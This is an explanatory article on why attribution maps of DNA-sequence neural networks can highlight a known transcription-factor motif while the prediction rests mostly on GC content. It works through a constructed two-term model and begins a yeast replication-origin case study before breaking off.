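# When a DNA model relies on base composition but its attribution map shows a known motif

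## Motifs, GC content and attribution maps

An attribution map scores each base of a DNA sequence and is meant to show how much that base contributed to a neural network's prediction. Biologists make these maps for networks that predict, from sequence alone, whether a given protein will bind a stretch of DNA or whether the stretch will be active in a given kind of cell. The highest scores often fall on a short pattern that laboratory work had already tied to the protein. This is not enough to conclude that the network has learned the biology, because bound and unbound DNA also differ in simpler ways, especially in the share of bases that are G or C. A network can get most of its accuracy from that share while its map still shows the pattern.

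### Transcription factors and their motifs

A strand of DNA is a sequence of bases, each of which is A, C, G or T. In the double helix, A pairs with T, and C pairs with G. Transcription factors are proteins that bind DNA at particular short sequences and help switch genes on or off. They work mostly at promoters, where a cell starts copying a gene into RNA, and at enhancers, which can be far from the genes they affect.

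A factor's motif is the short DNA pattern it prefers to bind. Faltejsková, Šulc and Vondrášek (2026), in *Nonconsensus flanking sequence of hundreds of base pairs*, put the usual length at 6 to 12 bases, with an average near ten. In a genome of three billion bases, any given ten-base sequence would appear about 3,000 times on each strand by chance if all four bases were equally common and independent of each other. A factor occupies only a fraction of the sites that match its motif. Binding also depends on whether the DNA is accessible and which other proteins bind nearby, as Ovek Baydar, Rauluseviciute and colleagues (2025) note in *JASPAR 2026*, the latest paper on an open database of motifs.

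The usual way to write a motif down is a position weight matrix. One lines up the known binding sites, counts how often each base occurs at each position, and turns the frequencies into weights:

$$w_{b,i} = \log_2 \frac{p_{b,i}}{q_b}$$

Here $p_{b,i}$ is the frequency of base $b$ at position $i$ of the sites, and $q_b$ is its frequency in background DNA. If 90% of sites have a G at some position and the background frequency is 25%, G gets a weight of about 1.85 there, while a base found in 3% of sites gets about −3.1. The score of a candidate site is the sum of the weights of its bases. This assumes that each position contributes independently, which Ovek Baydar and colleagues list among the known limitations of the format. The weights also depend on the background, so in DNA that is 65% G and C, the same G gets a weight of only about 1.5.

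### GC content and CpG islands

GC content is the fraction of bases that are G or C. It is about 40% across the human genome but varies a lot from place to place, and much of the variation involves CpGs, in which a C is followed directly by a G. Human DNA has only about 20% of the CpGs expected from its GC content, according to *HBA-DEALS*. This is because cells attach methyl groups to most of the Cs in CpGs, and a methylated C tends to decay into T. Repair enzymes often miss the error because T is a normal base, as *Relating gene expression evolution with CpG content changes* explains, so CpGs disappear over evolutionary time.

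Some stretches escape. Where the DNA carries no methyl groups in the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, the CpGs survive, and these stretches are the CpG islands. A common definition asks for at least 200 bases, a GC content above 50%, and more than 0.6 times the number of CpGs expected from the counts of C and G:

$$\frac{\text{observed}}{\text{expected}} = \frac{N_{CpG} \times L}{N_C \times N_G}$$

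where $L$ is the length of the stretch. Take an island of 1,000 bases that is 65% G and C, split evenly. One would expect about 106 CpGs in it, and the density of one per ten bases that *Orphan CpG Islands Identify Numerous Conserved Promoters in the Mammalian Genome* gives for real islands comes to 100. Ordinary DNA of the same length, at 40% GC and a fifth of the expected rate, would have about eight.

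CpG islands make up only about 1% of the genome, but *Aberrant Methylation of LINE-1 Transposable Elements* cites an estimate that about 70% of annotated gene promoters have one. Researchers disagree about whether the islands have a function. *Explaining the correlations among properties of mammalian promoters* presents the case that they are a passive by-product, marking promoters that happen to be active and unmethylated in the germ line, and contrasts it with the view that they help to loosen the packing of the DNA.

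Regulatory DNA outside CpG islands also tends to be richer in G and C, though to a lesser degree. Accessible regions in heart tissue, heart gene promoters and enhancers all average between 47 and 49% GC, according to *OccuPeak*, more than random stretches of the genome. Faltejsková and colleagues looked at 10,000 bases around the binding sites of ten human transcription factors in several cell lines. In most experiments, GC content rose from about 45% to about 55% towards the site, and the GC-rich stretch was typically 2,000 to 4,000 bases long. Exceptions included the factor NFRKB in one breast cancer line, where GC content dipped. The share of sites overlapping CpG islands ranged from 7% for NANOG to 57% for MYC, but CpGs remained more frequent around the sites even after the team removed all regions that touched an island.

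In the same work, a simple clustering method sorted regions from two different binding experiments with up to 70–80% accuracy, using only the difference in GC content between sequences. The researchers also scored the regions with weight matrices for more than 400 other human factors. In nearly all experiments, more than 150 of those factors appeared to have better matches near the binding site than far from it. When the researchers instead compared each window with a scrambled version of itself, which keeps the GC content but destroys the motifs, the number never exceeded 30, so most of the apparent motif signal came from GC content.

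GC-rich motifs occur more often by chance in GC-rich DNA, so motif and composition go together in real data. For example, GGGCGG is the core of the site preferred by SP1, a common human transcription factor. If bases were independent, it would occur about 18 times as often in DNA with 65% GC as in DNA with 40%, and a 1,000-base stretch at 65% GC would contain two or three copies by chance, counting both strands. Composition may also have a biological role. Faltejsková and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that GC-rich patches help guide transcription factors towards their sites. A network that relies on GC content may therefore be using a biologically relevant signal, even though it has not learned the motif.

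### From sequence to prediction

A network takes in DNA as numbers, usually in one-hot code, which represents A as 1000, C as 0100, G as 0010 and T as 0001. A sequence of length $L$ becomes a table of $L$ rows and four columns. Most of this work uses convolutional networks. Their first layer slides small tables of weights along the sequence, multiplies the weights by the inputs at each position and adds up the products, the same arithmetic as a scan with a weight matrix. Later layers combine the results into a single number $f(x)$ between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that the protein binds.

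The training data often come from ChIP-seq, an experiment that pulls a chosen protein out of cells along with the DNA attached to it and then sequences that DNA. Regions with many reads, called peaks, serve as positives. The negatives are sequences without a peak, taken from elsewhere in the genome or made by shuffling. Training adjusts the weights of the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one sequence with label $y$ (1 for bound, 0 for not) is

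$$-\,y \log f(x) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-f(x)\bigr).$$

Any feature that separates positives from negatives lowers this loss, and the formula contains no term that favours a motif over a count of Gs and Cs. Testing on held-out chromosomes does not show whether the network relies on the motif or on GC content. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. If positives are richer in G and C on every chromosome, a network that exploits the difference will do well on the held-out ones too.

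Many newer networks predict the whole experimental signal along a region instead of a yes or no. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) credit this shift with capturing more of how regulatory DNA is organised. The contrast between positive and negative sequences matters most clearly in the yes-or-no task.

### How attribution maps are computed

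In silico mutagenesis is the most direct method. It changes each base in turn to each of the three alternatives and records what happens to the output:

$$\Delta_{i,b} = f(x_{i \to b}) - f(x)$$

where $x_{i \to b}$ is the sequence with base $b$ placed at position $i$. The result is a map of $4 \times L$ numbers, with zeros for the bases already present, as *Global importance analysis* describes it. The cost is $3L$ runs of the network, or 1,800 for a sequence of 600 bases.

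A saliency map gets by with one backward pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, introduced it for photographs: take the gradient of the output with respect to every input value, and for each pixel keep the largest absolute value across the colour channels. On DNA the four bases take the place of the colours:

$$M_i = \max_{b} \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,b}} \right|$$

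The gradient describes how the output would respond to a very small change in the input, so saliency approximates mutagenesis with less computation. Both methods can fail when the output has levelled off. For example, if a sequence contains two copies of a motif and either is enough for a confident prediction, damaging one copy doesn't change the output and the gradient is zero, so both copies look unimportant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) calls this the saturation problem.

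Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids it by measuring the gradient along a whole path. The method starts from a reference input $x'$, also called a baseline, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Suppose a function of one variable rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the input's saliency is also zero. With a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. The integrated gradient is therefore $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output.

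That agreement is an instance of a general property called completeness. The scores always add up to the output minus the reference output:

$$\sum_i IG_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness means that if a network outputs 0.9 for a sequence and 0.1 for the reference, the attribution scores sum to 0.8. This rules out some errors, but it fixes only the total. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients assigns the whole output to the smaller input, while another method, from the economics of cost sharing, assigns half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

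DeepLIFT, introduced by Shrikumar and colleagues, has the same property, called summation-to-delta. It runs the network on the input and on the reference, measures how much each internal unit differs between the two runs, and passes shares of the final difference back layer by layer. For a unit whose input changes by $\Delta x$ and whose output changes by $\Delta y$, the basic rule sets a multiplier of $\Delta y / \Delta x$. DeepLIFT then multiplies the multipliers along a path, much as the chain rule multiplies derivatives. In the one-variable example, the output changes by 1 while the input changes by 2, so the multiplier is one half and the contribution is again 1.

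Both methods need a reference, and DNA has no obvious neutral one. For integrated gradients, *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* used an input of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any DNA sequence. For a variant called expected gradients, it used ten random shuffles of the sequence itself. DeepLIFT's designers got sensible results on DNA with either the background frequencies of the four bases or shuffled sequences. They advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" The choice matters here because a shuffled reference has the same composition as the input, so it largely cancels whatever composition adds to the output.

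Attention maps instead show weights that some networks compute internally to set how strongly each position draws on the others. They don't measure any effect on the output. Researchers still dispute whether these weights explain a prediction, as Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*. Nagai and colleagues add that the maps for single sequences are often noisy.

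### From a map to a claim about biology

Each attribution map covers a single sequence, so researchers usually pool thousands of maps. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard program for this. TF-MoDISco adds up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence and compares the totals with a null distribution, which can come from maps of dinucleotide-shuffled sequences (random reorderings that keep the count of every pair of adjacent bases). It cuts out the windows whose totals pass a threshold based on this distribution, called seqlets, and groups similar ones into recurring patterns. By default, if fewer than 3% of windows pass, the program relaxes the threshold until 3% do, so even maps with very little above the noise will produce some seqlets for clustering.

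Tomtom is the usual tool for naming the patterns. It compares a pattern with every motif in a database and reports how likely a match that close would be by chance. *FABIAN-variant 2026* counts 39,025 weight matrices for human transcription factors in nine collections. At an uncorrected threshold of 0.05, a meaningless pattern should match about 50 of the 1,019 vertebrate motifs in JASPAR, so the calculation has to correct for the number of comparisons. Related factors also have nearly the same motif, so a good match often identifies a family of factors but not the specific member. *Predictive analyses of regulatory sequences with EUGENe* warns that Tomtom can be inaccurate on patterns taken from a network's filters.

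*WTKO-CNN* (Dey, 2026) uses this kind of procedure from start to finish. The data came from ATAC-seq, which finds accessible DNA, in normal mouse cells and in cells lacking one of three regulatory proteins. Dey trained a network to tell 600-base regions that were open only in the normal cells from regions open only in the altered ones. Its accuracies on two held-out chromosomes were 68%, 84% and 79% for the three proteins. Dey then computed saliency maps, took the three highest positions in each test sequence, cut out 20 bases around each, clustered the pieces, extracted motifs with MEME and named them with Tomtom. Many of the names make sense. For example, in the comparison of normal cells with cells lacking EBF1, some of the patterns matched the motif of the EBF family, which includes EBF1.

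Other clusters are harder to interpret. For the protein LSD1, the largest cluster held 111 of the 243 pieces, and its consensus sequence was a run of Cs with a single G. Tomtom matched the motifs from this cluster to factors of the SP and KLF families, which prefer GC-rich sites, and to several unrelated factors. A network that recognises SP sites could produce such a cluster, but perhaps so could one that responds to C and G in general. As a check, Dey searched the same regions for enriched motifs with HOMER, a standard program, and found many of the same families. But HOMER examines only the sequences, so the agreement shows that the motifs were present, not that the network used them.

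Ovek Baydar and colleagues have since used the same approach on a large scale. They trained 1,259 networks on human ChIP-seq data and applied DeepLIFT and TF-MoDISco to them, which gave 353 patterns for 240 factors. They kept patterns supported by independent laboratory evidence, and they acknowledge that they checked this by matching the patterns against existing motifs. This filter is sensible for a catalogue of binding preferences, but it does not estimate how much each network relied on the motif extracted from it.

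### Plausible and faithful

Research on explaining language models has useful words for this gap. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. For a DNA network, a plausible map is one that agrees with what biologists already believe about the factor, and a faithful map is one that correctly reports what the output depends on. The two properties can come apart in either direction:

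| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | The map marks the known motif, and the prediction depends on it. | The map marks the known motif, but the prediction depends mostly on GC content. |
| **Implausible** | The map spreads its scores over Gs and Cs everywhere, and the network does count them. | The map is blank or scattered, although the network uses a motif (two copies that saturate the output, for instance). |

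The two cells in the top row look identical to someone looking at the map. A map of the kind at the bottom left may well look like noise to a biologist, even though it is correct. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because human judgement measures plausibility. They apply the same rule to labels that people supply in advance, and a database of known motifs is arguably a set of such labels.

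In genomics, the two ideas are easy to confuse. Chen and colleagues define faithfulness as agreement with the mechanism of the underlying model, but they describe assessing it in practice as "comparing the generated explanation to real data or expert knowledge", and mention binding motifs as a suitable case. This approach has some merit. If a network predicts binding accurately, and the motif is known to cause binding, then a map that shows the motif is some evidence that the network uses it. That evidence is weaker if something else in the data could have produced the same accuracy, as GC content often could.

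Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. This applies here because a network can use both a motif and GC content, and a map can correctly show one but omit the other. Researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree.

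An attribution map that highlights a known motif shows that the sequence contains the motif, but a scan with a weight matrix would have found that without a network. If the map came from in silico mutagenesis, it also shows that changing single bases of the motif changes the model's output for that sequence. A further experiment is needed to test whether the prediction would hold if other bases with the same GC content replaced the motif, and another to measure how much accuracy the model would lose across thousands of sequences with such replacements. A network can respond to a motif wherever it occurs and still get most of its accuracy from GC content.

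## A worked example of a motif-shaped map from a model that counts G and C

An attribution map can show a clear motif even when GC content contributes twice as much to the prediction. A model with two terms is enough to produce this. The one below is constructed: nobody trained it on data, and its round coefficients serve only to keep the arithmetic easy. It reads 500 bases and computes a logit, a score that a sigmoid function then converts into a probability of binding:

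$$z = -3 + 40\,(g - 0.5) + 2m, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $g$ is the GC fraction, and $m$ equals 1 if a ten-base motif is intact and 0 if any of its bases has changed. Suppose six of the motif's bases are G or C. The table gives the logit, with the probability in brackets, for sequences with $g = 0.50$ and $g = 0.60$. This difference in GC fraction is about as large as the one Faltejsková and colleagues measured around real binding sites.

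| | Motif absent | Motif intact |
|---|---|---|
| **GC 0.50** | −3 (5%) | −1 (27%) |
| **GC 0.60** | 1 (73%) | 3 (95%) |

Raising the GC content adds 4 to the logit, and adding the motif adds 2. At a 50% cut-off, the model classifies both GC-rich sequences as bound and the other two as unbound, whether or not they contain the motif.

### Peak height and total contribution

Take the GC-rich sequence with the motif, which has 300 Gs and Cs and a logit of 3. Changing one G or C to A or T lowers $g$ by 1/500, which lowers the logit by 40/500, or 0.08. If the base belongs to the motif, the change also destroys the motif and costs another 2. The full set of results from in silico mutagenesis is short:

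| Change | Outside the motif | Inside the motif |
|---|---|---|
| G or C to A or T | −0.08 | −2.08 |
| A or T to G or C | +0.08 | −1.92 |
| G to C, A to T, or the reverse | 0 | −2.00 |

In the map, the motif's letters are 26 times taller than the other Gs and Cs. A map of the probability would exaggerate the gap further. Breaking the motif lowers the probability by about 0.24, while losing a G or C elsewhere lowers it by about 0.004, a ratio of 63. The ratio is larger because the sigmoid is nearly flat at 95% and gets steeper as the logit falls. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend scoring the logit for a related reason. Once the probability has levelled off near 1, scoring the probability can give a smaller score to a larger contribution to the logit.

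The numbers in the table are correct, but it is a mistake to read the tallest peak as the main reason for the prediction. Mutagenesis measures the effect of changing one base at a time, and changing any single base of an all-or-nothing motif can remove the whole 2. Composition contributes 4, because this sequence has 50 more Gs and Cs than one at GC 0.50, each worth 0.08. It would take 25 changes from G or C to A or T, all outside the motif, to lower the prediction as much as breaking the motif once.

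Neither the height of the peak nor the sum of its scores measures what the motif contributes. Each of the ten motif bases gets a score of about 2, so they add up to about 20, but removing the whole motif would lower the model's output by only 2. Researchers often centre the map before plotting it. *Predicting dynamic expression patterns in budding yeast*, for example, subtracts the mean of the four values at each position and keeps the value of the base that is present. In the constructed model this gives +0.04 to a G or C outside the motif, −0.04 to an A or T, and +1.54 to a G or C inside it, so the ratio of a G or C's score inside the motif to its score outside rises from 26 to more than 38. The composition terms now add up to 4, which is correct relative to an even mix of the four bases, but the motif terms add up to 15, still more than seven times too much.

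Nagai and colleagues distinguish methods that probe local sensitivity from methods that estimate additive contributions. Mutagenesis probes local sensitivity, so its map would be a good guide to which single mutation would do the most damage. That is often the practical question, for instance when a geneticist wants to know which variant in a patient's DNA might disrupt binding. However, the map would not reliably show how much of the prediction would remain without the motif.

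### What the reference changes

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT avoid the overcounting, because their scores must add up to the output minus the reference output. In the constructed model the composition part is easy to write down. If a fraction $g_{\text{ref}}$ of the reference is G or C, position $i$ receives on average

$$c_i = 0.08\,(s_i - g_{\text{ref}})$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for a G or C and 0 for an A or T. These scores add up to $40\,(g - g_{\text{ref}})$. The motif receives 2 in total, provided that the reference lacks it. Methods differ in how they divide the 2 among the ten bases, and an equal split would give 0.2 to each.

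Shuffled copies of the input have the same GC content as the input, 0.60, so each G or C scores +0.032 and each A or T scores −0.048. The 300 positive terms add up to 9.6 and the 200 negative terms to −9.6, so composition contributes nothing in total, and the remaining difference of 2 is attributed entirely to the motif. With a reference at GC 0.50, each G or C scores +0.04 and each A or T scores −0.04, and these terms add up to 4.

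| Reference | GC of the reference | Logit of the reference | Total for composition | Total for the motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copies of the input | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 25% of each base | 0.50 | −3 | 4 | 2 |
| 30% A, 20% C, 20% G, 30% T | 0.40 | −7 | 8 | 2 |
| All zeros | 0 | −23 | 24 | 2 |

Researchers have used all four references. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon* compared each input with 20 dinucleotide-shuffled copies. The first paper on DeepLIFT, *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), adjusted the first layer of its DNA network so that an input of zeros produced the average response to the four bases, which is equivalent to a reference with 25% of each. The unequal frequencies in the third row come from the simulated DNA in the later paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, who also point out that multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses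 an all-zero reference. The 24 in the last row includes credit for every G and C in the sequence, even though an ordinary unbound sequence also contains many.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) describes the reference value as a "typical uninformative background value". Shuffled copies do not fit this description here, because the model gives them a logit of 1 and a 73% probability of binding. They already carry most of the evidence that led to the prediction. They are still a sensible choice for finding motifs, since they show what the order of the bases adds once composition is fixed. Explaining why the model classifies this sequence as bound and a typical negative as unbound requires a reference that resembles the negatives. If the negatives have a GC content of 0.50, the second row gives the appropriate totals.

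The map is misleading even with the appropriate reference. With an equal split, each G or C in the motif gets 0.24 in the second row and each one elsewhere gets 0.04. The motif is still six times taller, although composition contributes twice as much. Unlike the mutagenesis scores, these scores have the correct sum, so adding them up inside and outside the motif shows that most of the contribution lies outside.

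### How chance runs of G and C get the name of a motif

With the motif term set to zero, the model is $z = -3 + 40\,(g - 0.5)$. It ignores the order of the bases, so a perfect analysis should find no motif. Using a reference at GC 0.50, its map gives +0.04 to every G and C and −0.04 to every A and T. The map still has peaks where Gs and Cs cluster by chance. A sequence of 500 independent bases at GC 0.60 contains about 3 windows of ten bases made up only of G and C ($491 \times 0.6^{10}$), compared with about 0.5 at GC 0.50. Each of these windows has a total score of 0.40, while the average window at GC 0.60 scores 0.08.

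TF-MoDISco builds its motifs from those windows. Their scores are no higher than those in shuffled sequences, so a strict threshold would reject them. But by default the program keeps at least 3% of windows, which is about 15 in this sequence. Roughly 3 of these consist entirely of G and C, and nearly all the rest have a single A or T.

The program then compares the segments by the short words they share, on either strand, so a run of Cs can line up with a run of Gs. A thousand sequences at GC 0.60 contain about 1,200 runs of ten or more Gs and Cs, and more than 200 of these include GGGCGG, the core of SP1's site, on either strand. According to the technical note by Shrikumar and colleagues, a cluster needs only 30 segments by default to be kept as a pattern. The model gives GGGCGG the same score as CGCGCC or any other six Gs and Cs in a row, but clustering can still gather the copies of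 GGGCGG, and a logo drawn from them would look much like a motif.

TF-MoDISco also uses hypothetical scores, which could expose the mistake at this stage. These scores estimate how much each of the other three bases would contribute at a position. In the composition model, G and C have identical hypothetical scores everywhere, whereas a model that had learned SP1's site should penalise at least some swaps between them. The naming step usually drops this information. For instance, *Mapping functional non-coding variation in individual human genomes* extracted the base frequencies of each pattern and used Tomtom to match them to known motifs. It found that small differences in the frequencies could change the best match between individuals, so it let the top five matches vote for a group of similar motifs. The vote makes the label more stable, but a pile of GC-rich segments could still receive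 a stable label, since SP and KLF factors have very similar motifs.

The clearest documented cases of such false matches come from motif enrichment analysis, which counts matches to known weight matrices in a set of sequences and compares the count with a background set. This method uses no neural network, but the chance matches arise in the same way. In *oPOSSUM-3*, Kwon, Arenillas and colleagues (2012) scored 1,256 mouse regions bound by the factor Nfe2L2, with an average GC content of 43%, against three backgrounds. A background with 37% GC made GC-rich motifs look over-represented, and one with 51% did the same for AT-rich motifs. Most of the inflated ranks disappeared when the background matched the regions in GC content. The 37% background was a reasonable choice, since it came from the control data of the same experiment.

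Nfe2L2's own motif stood out against all three backgrounds. A correct result can therefore appear with a list of false ones, so finding the expected factor at the top does not show that the factors below it are correct. Even with a matched background, Klf4 and Sp1 stayed in the top five by one of the scores, though at 21.6 and 18.2 they were far below Nfe2L2 at 238. These factors may bind some of the regions. Some bias may also have remained, because matching the total of G and C does not match the number of CpGs.

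Worsley Hunt, Mathelier and colleagues (2014) made a broader comparison in *Improving analysis of transcription factor binding sites within ChIP-Seq data*, using 43 human ChIP-seq datasets, 166 weight matrices and ten kinds of background. Random genomic sequences skewed the results of some datasets towards GC-rich motifs, which the paper illustrates with E2F1. Genomic sequences with a matched GC distribution performed best. Dinucleotide shuffles also avoided the skew, and when they were used as background, the factor from the experiment ranked in the top five in more than 60% of the datasets.

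Tool builders now treat the problem as routine. *TFmotifView* warns users when the median GC content of their regions differs from that of the controls by more than five bases in 100, half the gap in the constructed example. *Transcriptional regulatory control of mammalian nephron progenitors* reports that GC-rich motifs appeared more often in promoters simply because promoters are GC-rich, and the researchers corrected for this using random positions at the same distances from genes. The Biostars post *HOMER Results* quotes HOMER's documentation, which attributes low-complexity motifs to a systematic bias between the two sets of sequences, commonly in GC content.

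A GC-rich motif name can still be right. *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures* analysed a network trained on accessible DNA in human immune cells and found that KLF was among the five motif families that genetic variants disrupted most often. The researchers consider this consistent with the established roles of these factors in immune cells, which is reasonable. But a network that counts Gs and Cs could also add to the KLF tally, and the pattern would have the same name whether the network had learned the motif or was counting bases.

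### Processing steps that remove a diffuse signal

The same procedures that can turn a chance run into a motif can also hide the contribution of composition. In the model with the motif, and with shuffled references, a ten-base window outside the motif has an expected total of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.12, while the window on the motif has a total of 2. Shuffled sequences scored in the same way produce the same spread around 0, so a threshold based on them keeps the motif and discards nearly everything else. This is right for a program that searches for motifs, but a report that lists only the surviving patterns does not show the contribution of GC content.

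If the user supplies no shuffled sequences, TF-MoDISco estimates the noise from the map itself. It fits a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, on the assumption that scores of low magnitude are mostly noise. The contribution of composition consists almost entirely of such scores. By default, at most 20% of windows can pass, so the program would discard at least four-fifths of them even if the signal were spread evenly. Users can change these limits. The study of MORC3 set the minimum to zero and the maximum to 100%. This removes the requirement that at least 3% of windows pass, which is one source of false patterns, but it does not recover a diffuse signal.

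Some evidence suggests that thresholds also remove weak contributions in practice. *Machine-guided design of cell-type-targeting cis-regulatory elements* compares TF-MoDISco with STREME, a program that searches the sequences themselves for enriched motifs. TF-MoDISco found every motif with a positive contribution that agreed well with the network's scores, but it missed a few with small to moderate negative contributions. The researchers suspect that these motifs' scores fell below the threshold too often. Even a short motif with a modest score is much easier to detect than a composition signal of 0.04 per base.

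Later filters act on the patterns. *CREsted*, a software package for modelling enhancers, discards patterns that occur only once in its pooled results if their information content falls below a chosen value. Information content measures how fixed the bases are. A position that is always G has 2 bits, while one that is G or C with equal probability has 1. A pattern that accurately described a preference for any mixture of G and C would therefore have half the information of a fixed sequence of the same length. This filter removes a lot of clutter but favours GC-rich patterns that happen to resemble a specific motif over those that look like plain composition.

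The gradient correction is a different kind of step, because it repairs a real defect in the map. At each position, the four entries of a one-hot code add up to 1, and the points that satisfy this condition form a surface called a simplex. All DNA lies on it, so training places no constraint on how a network behaves elsewhere. The gradient, however, can point off the surface and pick up this arbitrary behaviour. Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the unwanted component by subtracting the mean over the four bases:

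$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{i,b} = G_{i,b} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b'} G_{i,b'}$$

We can see what subtracting the mean repairs by adding the term $0.5\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$ to the constructed model at one position outside the motif. The term is zero for every DNA sequence, so the predictions stay the same. But the raw gradient at that position rises by 0.5 for all four bases, and the map shows a spike more than six times as high as the composition scores around it. Subtracting the mean removes the spike exactly. In silico mutagenesis would not show the spike, because it runs the network only on DNA sequences.

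The defect is common in trained networks. Majdandzic and colleagues found that the gradient pointed more than 45 degrees away from the simplex at about 10 to 20% of positions. On synthetic sequences with known motifs, the correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true motif positions. They recommend always applying it to gradient-based maps.

The correction also treats composition correctly, but it makes the composition signal harder to notice. The raw gradient of the composition term is 0.08 for G and C and 0 for A and T at every position, so a saliency map has a uniform floor of 0.08 under the motif. After the correction, the values are +0.04 for G and C and −0.04 for A and T. Many plots keep only the score for the base that is present, which turns the floor into a row of small positive and negative scores that looks like noise. The composition scores still add up to 4, but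 a reader has to calculate the sum to see this.

The tests of the correction could not have shown a reliance on composition either. The synthetic sequences had an even mix of bases outside the inserted motifs, and two of the three measures of quality counted scores outside the motifs as errors. An accurate map of a network that counts Gs and Cs would do badly on those measures. For real ChIP-seq data, where nobody knows the true map, Majdandzic and colleagues used the average saliency map of 50 networks in its place. Averaging reduces random differences between networks, but if all 50 relied on GC content, the average map would reflect that. They say that the correction is no "magic bullet" and addresses only the noise from behaviour off the simplex.

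### A wrong map, a misread map and the wrong comparison

The map is wrong because its spike of 0.5 represents an effect that no change to the DNA could produce. Saturation also leads to wrong maps. Researchers can detect these errors by changing the bases in question and running the model again, and a better attribution method can fix them.

The mutagenesis map of the constructed model would pass that check at every position. The mistake is to infer from "this base has the largest effect on its own" that "this motif is the main reason for the prediction". A more accurate method would not help, because the map is already accurate. Calling a chance run of Gs and Cs an SP1 site is also a misreading. The map correctly shows that the run raises the output, but the same number of Gs and Cs scattered across the sequence would raise it just as much.

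With shuffled references, the individual scores and their sum are correct, but a careful reader who adds them up will still conclude that composition contributes nothing. The scores are measured against sequences with equal GC content, while the reader wants to know what separates bound from unbound DNA. Only a different reference, or a direct change to the input's composition, can show that. In the constructed model, replacing the motif with ten other bases of the same composition lowers the logit from 3 to 1, and reducing the GC content to 0.50 with the motif intact lowers it from 3 to −1.

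## Yeast replication origins: the expected motif appears, but composition does much of the work

Researchers can't read the contributions of motif and composition from a trained network's formula, so they have to change the sequences and see how the output responds. Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae*, did this with networks that predict where budding yeast starts to copy its DNA. In one network, the attention peaks led to almost exactly the motif a yeast biologist would expect. But the network lost about half its advantage over guessing when the negative examples had the same base composition as the real origins.

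### Origins and the ACS

A yeast cell copies its chromosomes from many starting points, called replication origins. At each one, a complex of six proteins, the origin recognition complex (ORC), binds the DNA and loads a pair of rings called MCM around it. *Identification of 1600 replication origins in S. cerevisiae* (Foss, Lichauco and colleagues, 2024) describes how the rings later move apart and separate the two strands. Like a transcription factor, ORC in budding yeast prefers a short motif, the ARS consensus sequence (ACS). Its 11-base form is WTTTAYRTTTW, where W means A or T, Y means C or T, and R means A or G. A longer form has 17 bases.

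According to the review *Where and when to start*, changing a single base of the ACS can abolish an origin. Yet the yeast genome contains more than 12,000 matches to the ACS, and cells use only 300 to 400 of them under normal conditions. Piroozeh and colleagues estimate about 500 working origins. Matching 9 or 10 of the 11 bases is sometimes enough. Something other than the motif must therefore distinguish most origins from the thousands of unused matches.

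Origins are also rich in A and T, according to Piroozeh and colleagues, so the simple signal here is a surplus of those two bases relative to the rest of the genome. The ACS consists almost entirely of A and T. If bases were independent, exact matches to its 11-base form would be about four times as common in DNA with 30% GC as in DNA with 40%, so a network that detects one signal will usually detect the other.

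### Two kinds of negatives

The positives were 325 confirmed origins from OriDB, a database of yeast origins. The researchers extended the shorter ones to 500 bases with the DNA that flanks them in the genome, adding a random amount on each side so that a model couldn't use the origin's position to identify positives. They built two sets of negatives. The first contains 325 random stretches of the genome that don't overlap an origin. The second contains 298 stretches around ACS matches outside the known origins, and is paired with the 298 origins that contain a match.

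The second set of negatives removes motif strength as a clue, because its ACS matches scored 11.5 on average, close to the origins' 11.7. Matches in the random negatives averaged only 6.6. Neither set of negatives was matched to the origins in AT content.

The team trained two DNA language models, DNABERT and DNABERT-2, on each set. Both models first learn general patterns from whole genomes and are then trained further on a specific task. Both split DNA into pieces called tokens. DNABERT's tokens overlap and are four bases long here, while DNABERT-2 uses non-overlapping tokens of different lengths from a vocabulary of 4,096. The researchers repeated the training on seven random splits of the data, holding out 20% for testing each time. With random negatives, each test set has about 65 origins and 65 other sequences.

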